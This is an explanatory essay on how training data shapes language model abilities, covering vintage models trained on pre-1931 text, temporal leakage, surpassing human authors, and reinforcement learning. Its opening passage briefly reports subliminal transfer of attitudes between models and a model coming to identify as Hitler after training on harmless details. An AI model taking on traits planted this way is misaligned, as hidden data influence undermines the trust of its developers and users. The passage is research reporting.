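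*Subliminal Learning Across Models* suggests that the danger may be wider. It reports that favourable attitudes towards Catholicism, Stalin and New York City passed between different families of models through normal-looking text. Prose can carry more faint hints than a list of numbers, so the mechanism may be different. Researchers also disagree about how far the original effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites one work that calls the effect an artefact of LoRA and a July 2026 reply that reports it at every LoRA size, given enough data and a suitable learning rate.

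A model can also infer a character from scattered facts, much as it might infer a deleted date. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on harmless details about an unnamed person, such as a favourite soup and composer. The model inferred that the details fitted Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

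## Models trained only on old text

Selecting text by date excludes a subject more reliably than filtering does, because nobody in 1930 could have explained how to write a Python program. A model trained only on text from before a chosen date is called a vintage language model, a phrase Levine and colleagues credit to Owain Evans. If such a model can do something nobody had thought of by that date, it can't have copied that from its training text.

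### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

To find out how much the old text hurt the model's performance, the team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and computing power on recent web pages from FineWeb. The twin did better on average in standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on knowledge tests. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numbers.

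The rest of the knowledge gap can't be attributed to the date alone, because the two corpora differ in other ways. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors in the old text and its different mix of subjects contribute to the gap. Training a twin on modern text with the same errors and the same mix would separate their effects from that of the date.

Old-fashioned language also affects scores. Luo and colleagues trained a vintage model called TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. They adapted HellaSwag, the test of continuing everyday scenes, by keeping only scenes that would have made sense before 1800, such as cooking and fishing, and having Claude rewrite some of them in the style of that time. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, the other model in the table, on text from before 1900. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 25%.

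| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy school science | Harder school science | Scenes in modern English | Scenes in older English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
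| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-4B scored 12 points lower on the rewritten scenes, less than 2 points ahead of talkie. Part of what looks like weaker reasoning in a vintage model is therefore unfamiliarity with modern English. But these models are still weak. In school science, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, did only slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many.

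On questions about its own period, talkie beats its twin. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) drew 866 questions from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930, and checked whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie chose correctly 44.0% of the time and the twin 34.1%. On filling in missing phrases and sentences, the scores were 39.5% and 18.2%. Talkie may have had an unfair advantage from training on some of the answers, because many of the test texts came from a collection of digitised library books that Levine and colleagues also acknowledge as a source. When models had to write their own answers, the vintage models were not competitive with commercial ones.

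### Writing programs

Programming is a good test of the coverage claim because the first electronic computers came after talkie's cutoff. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. They put a few solved examples in the prompt, let each model try every task 100 times, and counted a task as solved if any attempt was correct.

This is a generous measure. If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 is

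1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For p = 0.01, that comes to 63%. Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose web text included code. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale. All of their correct programs were either one simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a slightly altered copy of an example in the prompt.

The best of these solutions decoded a shift cipher. The prompt contained an encoding program that numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5 and keeps the remainder after division by 26. The letter w, number 22, becomes 27 and then 1, so the program writes b. Talkie had to write the decoder, and it did so by copying the program and changing "+ 5" to "− 5". Subtracting 5 from 1 gives −4, and adding 26 gives 22, the number for w.

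Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but they say the ability is still far from notable. The program contains only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied it 100 times with small random changes might have produced the right one by chance. Ciphers and the idea of undoing an addition were also already known in 1930. Talkie still had to connect a familiar idea to an unfamiliar notation, and its training text could not have included examples of that.

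In another experiment, reported in *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie and its twin on the same 100,000 step-by-step records of agents repairing modern software. Both models were then tested on a version of SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing real faults in published software. Talkie solved 4.48% of the 446 tasks, averaged over five runs, and the twin solved 5.75%, averaged over three.

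That is 20 tasks compared with about 26. Talkie's runs ranged from 16 to 23, so chance could account for part of the difference. It came strikingly close to a model trained on the modern web, even though Talkie's pretraining text contained nothing about computers.

The result doesn't contradict the coverage claim, though, because the fine-tuning data was full of code. Olmedo's 400,000 records of the same kind, described in *mini-coder* (2025), came to about 5.5 billion tokens. At the same average length, talkie's records would have come to about 1.4 billion. The experiment does count against the idea that pretraining data must cover a subject for a model to learn anything about it later.

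Low scores can also hide differences between models. If talkie and its twin could manage only the easiest repairs, the twin had little chance to use whatever else it had learned from the web. Olmedo fine-tuned a modern model with just 1.7 billion parameters on the larger set of records, and it solved 18.6% of a similar set of tasks, about four times talkie's share. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 4.0% to 26.8%. These modern models were fine-tuned on four times as many records as talkie and its twin, and they almost certainly had much more code in their pretraining text. The near tie might therefore not hold for models that are good at the task.

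It is also unclear how much the old text helped. Researchers could test this by giving the same fine-tuning to a network with no earlier training. If that network solved no tasks, talkie's training on old books and newspapers must have helped, perhaps by enabling it to follow an English description of a fault.

### Temporal leakage

All of these tests assume that the training corpus contains no information from after the model's cutoff. Such contamination, called temporal leakage, is hard to prevent. When Levine and colleagues asked an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, who was president of the United States in 1936 and which laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three of his New Deal laws, though it dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. A model trained only on text up to 1930 might have predicted the name, since Roosevelt was already governor of New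 York, but not laws that had yet to be written. Leakage also gave the version with 13 billion parameters some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Such facts can come from modern books catalogued with the wrong date, or from introductions or footnotes added later to old books. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to find documents with anachronistic words and phrases, but it evidently missed some.

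Post-training can also introduce modern knowledge and manners, because ordinary examples of helpful answers are full of both. Levine and colleagues made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and other old books with a regular structure. But they then had Claude judge the model's answers, and finished by training it on conversations between Claude and talkie. After this process, the smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern website.

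For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues were stricter. They built the tokenizer from the old text alone, so that its vocabulary would contain no modern words, and removed web addresses and publishers' details from the corpus. They also prepared the post-training examples differently:

1. They took each answer from a passage written before 1914. A program rejected any answer containing a word that was not in the passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".
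2. Claude wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked the questions for modern knowledge.
3. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions in the same way. It produced them for a much larger set of answers, and 287,860 pairs passed a final check by a language model.

Claude therefore had a hand in the questions but could not add its own words to the answers.

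The team tested each model for leakage by describing 1,744 historical events and asking it to explain each one and give the year. A model without leakage should be able to do this for some events from before its cutoff and for none from after it.

| Model | Earlier events, with correct year | Earlier events, any year | Later events, with correct year | Later events, any year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
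| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

These are the versions trained to answer questions. For TypewriterLM, it is the version trained on the larger set of pairs. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. Leakage was rare in all three models, but the test doesn't show that the stricter precautions worked better. TypewriterLM could explain only a fifth of the events from before 1914, which its corpus was supposed to cover, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too.

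Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. The catalogue may date a volume by the year the journal began, so a volume from 1964 passes the filter if the journal began before 1914.

Another check uses the loss. Both teams measured how surprised their models were by short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte:

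bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A description of 60 bytes with a total loss of 50 would score 50 / (0.693 × 60), or 1.2. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in their own model, while a modern model's surprise was about the same for events of every period. This confirms that the models trained on old text contain much less information about what came after their cutoffs, but a few leaked facts would barely change an average over many events.

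A few facts from after the cutoff may be enough to spoil a test of discovery. If only one token in 100,000 of talkie's corpus were that recent, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or roughly 20 books. As Luo and colleagues warn, the problem is likely to be worse for larger models, because they learn more from rare passages.

### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Talkie is unsuitable for this test because its training text runs to 1930. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes how the test might work. Researchers would keep the theory out of the training text, give the model the observations and consistency requirements that physicists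 had at the time, and see whether it invents principles like Einstein's.

The same work cites Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* as a recent attempt. Hla's cutoff of 1900 makes the task harder than Hassabis's version because it also excludes special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. GPT-1900 is too weak for a fair test. It scored no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, so a failure in physics would be very weak evidence about what text from before 1900 makes possible. An apparent success would need just as much care, because a small model that produces many answers will sometimes produce a phrase that sounds like Einstein, and a reader who knows the theory will notice it. Whoever writes the prompt also knows which observations turned out to matter, and choosing them is part of the discovery.

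Larger vintage models would make the test fairer. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But the vintage models that appeared that October extended the method to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese. *Wieszcz-XIX* names two larger projects, TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B, but both are smaller than talkie. Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

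Some researchers think that size is not the obstacle. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case: rain wets streets, it is raining, so the street is wet. Induction finds a rule from many cases. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes something that would explain it, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it must have rained. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but can't make the abductive "jump" to new axioms that a theory like Einstein's requires. His argument runs as follows:

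1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs axioms to start from.
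3. Einstein found the crucial axiom by imagining how it feels to fall freely, or to stand in an accelerating lift. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle.
4. Language models have no such physical experience, so they can't find axioms in this way.

Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, and might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. To test his argument, the training text would have to end before 1907, when Einstein published the idea of equivalence. A corpus with a 1911 cutoff that included German physics journals would already contain the step that Zahavy considers impossible.

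The weakest step is the claim that the axiom could come only from physical experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collects several objections to it. One, from a reply by Zheng-Xin, is that the same equations can be reached another way. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached them largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. But Feynman already knew what result he was aiming for, and quantum field theory didn't exist in 1911. Another objection, from Farmer, is that the equivalence principle may have come from recognising that inertial and gravitational mass are the same quantity. A diagram or an equation can reveal such an identity without any bodily experience.

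Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in separate units of size

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the light and h a constant. No imagined sensation led Planck to this. Classical physics implied that a hot body should give off infinite energy at high frequencies, and Balani and Panda argue that this absurd result forced a new axiom. Their history is doubtful, because Planck already had a formula that fitted the measured spectrum and was looking for a way to justify it. Data therefore played a larger part than they allow, which makes the case better evidence against Zahavy's fourth step than for their own view.

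Their own view is that a system will give up a theory only after it suffers physical consequences for its errors, and that a language model with fixed parameters never does. As evidence, they cite tests in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder problems while their answers remained about equally confident. These results show that models can fail to notice when they are wrong, but not that they could never notice or that the consequences would have to be physical.

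Zahavy did not test any models, and some of his evidence from 2024, such as models' trouble with basic arithmetic, is out of date. Models have since made impressive discoveries in mathematics, but these are mostly proofs from axioms that people had already accepted, so they don't settle the question.

*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tests more directly, in a small experiment, whether a model can work out a concept that is missing from its examples. The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No sum contained zero as a number or had zero as its answer, though the digit 0 did appear in answers such as 10. The models failed on sums that involved zero, such as 3 − 3. They had no such trouble when the researchers withheld another digit instead, so the difficulty was specific to zero.

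The models improved substantially after training on only tens or hundreds of examples containing zero, and those first trained on ordinary English needed about half as many. Zeng and colleagues had removed mathematical notation from that English, but they had turned numerals into words, so it probably still contained the word "zero". The models were also tiny, with at most 124 million parameters, and larger ones might need fewer examples or none. If a model can learn a missing concept from a few dozen examples, the relativity test might be spoiled by a few dozen pages of later text left in the training data by mistake.

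## Whether a model can surpass the people who wrote its text

A chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky already has a wider range than any one person. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use this example to introduce a narrower question: when can a model trained only to imitate do better than the people it imitates? They count a model as surpassing its authors if

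R(model) > the highest of R(author 1), R(author 2), …, R(author k)

where R is the average score on some test. The model has to beat the best single author on the whole test. It doesn't have to know anything that the authors don't know between them.

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can surpass the people who wrote its text. It can average out their errors, rely on each writer where that writer is strong, or combine knowledge that no single writer had.

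### Averaging out errors

Averaging needs more than exact imitation to lift a model above the best author in its training text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the case in which all authors answer the same questions equally often. A perfect imitator then gives each answer as often as the authors do, so its score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best author's score. The ceiling claim is correct under these conditions.

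A small change in how the model is used removes this limit. Models normally pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they have learned. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the choice is. The program usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the likelier one comes up 60% of the time at τ = 1, 69% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always gives the answer that most of its authors would give, so its output amounts to a majority vote among them.

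Suppose three authors answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such authors, it would be right about 98% of the time.

A majority vote doesn't correct errors that authors share. If three authors are each right 60% of the time but make the same mistakes because they learned from the same faulty textbook, their majority is also right 60% of the time, and adding more authors who learned from that textbook doesn't help. Sampling at a low temperature can even make a model less accurate. If 70% of authors believe a myth, a model that samples at τ = 1 gives the right answer 30% of the time, while a model that always picks the most likely answer repeats the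 myth every time.

Abreu and colleagues tested averaging with an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from simulated authors who each got 20% of the facts right and made independent errors in the rest. With text from 100 authors and a temperature of zero, the model got more than 80% of the facts right. At a temperature of 1, it stayed close to 20%.

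Authors who are usually wrong can produce a model that is usually right when their wrong answers differ. If about 20 of the 100 authors name the correct birthplace, say, and the other 80 name many different towns, the correct one still gets the most votes. On a yes-or-no question, those 80 would all give the same wrong answer, and it would get the most votes.

### The chess experiment

The idea that a model's output works like a vote among the people who wrote its text comes from an experiment with chess. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. They gave the models no board or rules. They trained each version only on games by players rated no higher than a fixed limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. To calculate each model's rating, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different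 strengths.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The first model exceeded its limit by about 500, and a player with that lead over an opponent should win more than 90% of the points. The gain disappeared at higher temperatures, as the proof predicts.

To find out where it came from, the researchers had Stockfish judge the moves of the model limited to 1000.

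| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice | Moves among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lower temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the vote usually removes the blunder and leaves a reasonable move.

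The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough. In positions that occurred often, players' moves varied most in the games limited to 1000 and least in those limited to 1500. The researchers say a 1000-rated player can be thought of as a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player can't be thought of as a 2000-rated player who does the same. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique.

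Even where it worked, the vote only removed errors. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence that a model produced solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Using each author where that author is strong

Averaging fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if the people who know better write more about the subject. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly and 30% of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates them exactly answers 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the questions correctly. If both write equally about everything, the model scores 60%. Exact imitation can succeed in the first case because the doctor and lawyer don't answer the same questions equally often, whereas the proof assumed that everyone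 does.

Abreu and colleagues derive a general condition for two authors, a and b. The model can surpass both only if the average over the test questions of

(score of a − score of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b)

is above zero. In other words, whoever is better at a question should also tend to write more about it. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Abreu and colleagues divided the invented world into 5,000 subjects and gave each simulated author only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough authors and each wrote mostly about familiar subjects, the model's accuracy was close to perfect. The simulated authors' mistakes seem to have been random here too, so averaging probably contributed. A stricter test would give all the non-experts the same wrong belief.

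### Combining what different authors know

Some questions have answers that no author knows. One author may know who wrote a certain film, and another may know which award that writer received. Neither can say which award the film's writer received, but a model trained on both authors' text could.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues gave each author a separate part of the invented world and trained a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters on the authors' text. The text included 80,000 combined facts, each joining two facts from the same author's part, but the test questions required facts from two authors. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, although it had learned nearly all the single facts. Rephrasing the single facts in different ways raised the score to 37%.

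The low score counts against the idea that networks tend to learn simple solutions. Abreu and colleagues reason that a model could either memorise each combined fact or learn the single facts and a way to chain them together. Chaining should be the simpler solution once the combined facts outnumber the single ones by enough to offset the complexity of the extra step. There were 80,000 combined facts and about 54,500 single ones, yet the model failed on most new combinations. Either the extra step adds a lot of complexity for a transformer, or the transformer's tendency towards simple solutions is weak.

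Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the connecting fact, here the writer's name, before answering. This step splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some author could answer.

The result is modest, because anyone who had read both authors could also have answered these questions. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three routes covers discovering a new skill. Developers can also train models on scored attempts, and this training isn't limited to imitation.

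### Predicting what the authors could not

Another argument against the ceiling is that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a list in which each line shows the product of two prime numbers, then the primes themselves. Writing the line "8633, 89, 97" takes one multiplication. Predicting it from left to right requires factoring 8,633, which is harder, and for very large primes no known method is practical on ordinary computers.

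Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records experimental results that the scientists may not have expected, and a news story may report events that nobody foresaw. Other passages took hours to write, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. An actor who can guess exactly which mistakes a character would make is less error-prone than the character. So a highly capable predictor might still write like a mediocre author when the prompt suggests one.

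*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the argument with a hypothetical model trained on text up to 1601. The model has to predict the positions of Mars in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's notebooks. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion, but a model that did would predict his notes better, so training would favour whatever parts of the model came closer to those laws.

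There is some direct evidence that models can predict outcomes better than specialists. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 summaries of recent studies and changed the findings in a copy of each. The task was to pick the original from each pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 66.2% for those who rated their own expertise on a given question highest.

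The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they weren't just relying on awkward wording. They also showed no sign of having memorised the summaries. But choosing between two given results is easier than predicting one without being given options, and the models had been trained on far more of the literature than any neuroscientist has read. They may have succeeded by combining many weak findings, which is close to averaging.

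### Whether training meets the demand

One objection is that training may never reach a lower loss, even if one is possible. For example, a model that could foresee lottery draws would have a lower loss on a list of winning numbers, but no amount of training will give it that ability. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay complained that its argument is about the training task, while its title makes a claim about the trained model.

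Another reviewer replied that the essay is about the direction training pushes a model, not the lowest possible loss. If a human expert would give the correct outcome a probability of 0.6, matching the expert gives a loss of 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22, so the loss keeps falling past the human level. This refutes the argument that imitating people must limit a model to their ability, but it doesn't establish how far any real model will get. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise claims only that models can surpass people this way "in principle", and its footnote on the limits of current models cites research on orbits.

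In that research, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to give the force of gravity on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

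m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The model's forces were poor. When a program searched for formulas that fitted them, it found a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems, and some left out the distance altogether.

The failure depended partly on the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used ordinary numbers and added small errors to the past positions during training, which made the model's forecasts more stable. When this model was given up to 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits, but when it was given only two, it encoded Newton's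 gravitational force.

The version with ellipses also made more accurate forecasts. Lower prediction error therefore doesn't always lead to the deeper law, because a good description of the curve may predict more accurately.

For the Brahe example, though, a model only has to find the ellipse, because Brahe never found that either. Liu and colleagues' model learned it from positions alone, which supports the claim on the book's website. But that model was trained only on simulated orbits with the Sun at the centre, while Brahe watched Mars from a moving Earth. His notes would also be a tiny part of any general corpus, and by Huang and colleagues' utility rule, a model of limited size might lower its loss most by ignoring them.

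### What filtering could take away

All three of Abreu's routes need a corpus with many different authors. Averaging needs authors who make different mistakes about the same thing. Selection needs specialists who write mostly about what they know. Combination needs facts that fit together, and many examples of people combining them.

Strict filtering could reduce this variety. This is an inference, since none of these studies filtered a corpus and then checked whether the model still surpassed the people who wrote its text. The closest evidence is a survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, which found that models tend to do better when trained on all the labels people gave the data, including conflicting ones, than when trained on only the majority's label or only the cases where everyone agreed. A filter that favours one style or a narrow range of sources might similarly remove writers whose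 errors would have cancelled out.

Filtering can also help, depending on how many authors it removes. Suppose a filter keeps one author who is right 70% of the time and discards others who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If it discards three, the model gains, because their majority would have been right only 64.8% of the time. If it discards 101, the model loses, because their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

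Removing duplicates should usually make averaging work better, since a mistake copied to 500 websites would otherwise count 500 times. Having one model rephrase much of the corpus could make it work worse, by putting the same mistake into thousands of texts whose authors had never made it.

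## Learning from feedback instead of text

A model trained to imitate human text can outperform every author of that text, but only by averaging, selecting or combining what they wrote. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this restriction, because the model learns from its own scored attempts, which can include good answers that no person wrote.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1:

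1. The developer collects problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, or programming tasks that come with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. In the researchers' own training runs, each round had 128 problems with eight attempts at each.
3. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right, or if its code passes every test, and 0 otherwise.
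4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in failed ones.
5. The changed model makes new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

People still supply the problems and the answers, but nobody has to write out a solution.

The size of each change depends on how an attempt compares with the others. In a simple version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and the failed ones −0.25. A common method called PPO also limits how far one round can move the model. For each token, it maximises

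min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage, r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token from a successful attempt gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight, but one that succeeds in 0.1% has only a 0.8% chance. This kind of feedback can therefore strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, and that starting ability usually comes from its pretraining text.

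### Counting what a model can do at all

To find out whether such training adds abilities, researchers need a measure that counts tasks a model solves only rarely. Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Levine and colleagues used the same idea when they tested talkie's Python programs, allowing 100 attempts per task.

Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make a larger number, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

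pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose one of 10 attempts is correct and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 126 leave out the correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Taking the success rate as 1/10 and computing 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 is simpler, but gives values that are too low on average.

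Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower it when it gets a hundred and needs only one success. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training solve one 90% of the time and the other never. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the base model would very likely solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

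| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 14 attempts. The trained model is better for a user who wants one good answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that it could solve before training.

### Do the trained models gain new abilities?

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in all their comparisons, which covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose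 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

On AIME, a hard American school competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current training makes a model find familiar solutions more reliably but doesn't teach it new ones.

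Guessing doesn't explain the base models' results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would still include the right one by chance 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution for five, and the trained model for four. The pattern was the same in programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests.

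The kind and amount of training are a more serious limitation. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they answered in a single turn, without tools or an environment to act in. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and all left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from eight to 32 helped slightly. They leave open whether the trained model would eventually overtake the base model with much more training, and suggest that agents that interact with an environment over many steps might learn something new.

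In this study, training on text from a stronger model extended what a small model could do, and the model learned more from this text than from feedback. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the base model at every number of attempts. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's ability came from.

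*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion. A curriculum is a sequence of problems of increasing difficulty, and simple arithmetic shows why the order could matter. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so it would almost never earn a reward. If it first practised on problems that need only one of the steps, it would earn rewards often enough to learn from them, and its success rate on each step might rise to 90%. Its chance of solving the five-step problem would then be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

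Whether that counts as a new ability depends on what "new" means. The base model could already take each of the five steps, but it would have had only a 1% chance of putting them all together even once in 1,024 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the trained model would have learned to solve a problem that the base model could not.

The idea that an ability is "already in" the base model is imprecise for another reason. A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible text is in the model in that sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after enough attempts. For an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, that would take about 10⁵³⁰ attempts. Their finding is informative because their base models succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which anyone with a modest budget can make. It is little evidence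 about problems that the base model would need a billion attempts to solve.

### Feedback during use

A model can also benefit from feedback without changing its parameters. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026, University of Southern California) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rare programming language with an unusually strict compiler (the program that checks code and translates it into a form the computer can run). GitHub, where programmers share their code, has about 2,300 projects in Idris, compared with 33,000 in Erlang and 24 million in Python. GPT-5 solved 39% of the Idris exercises, compared with 74% of the matching exercises in Erlang and 90% in Python.

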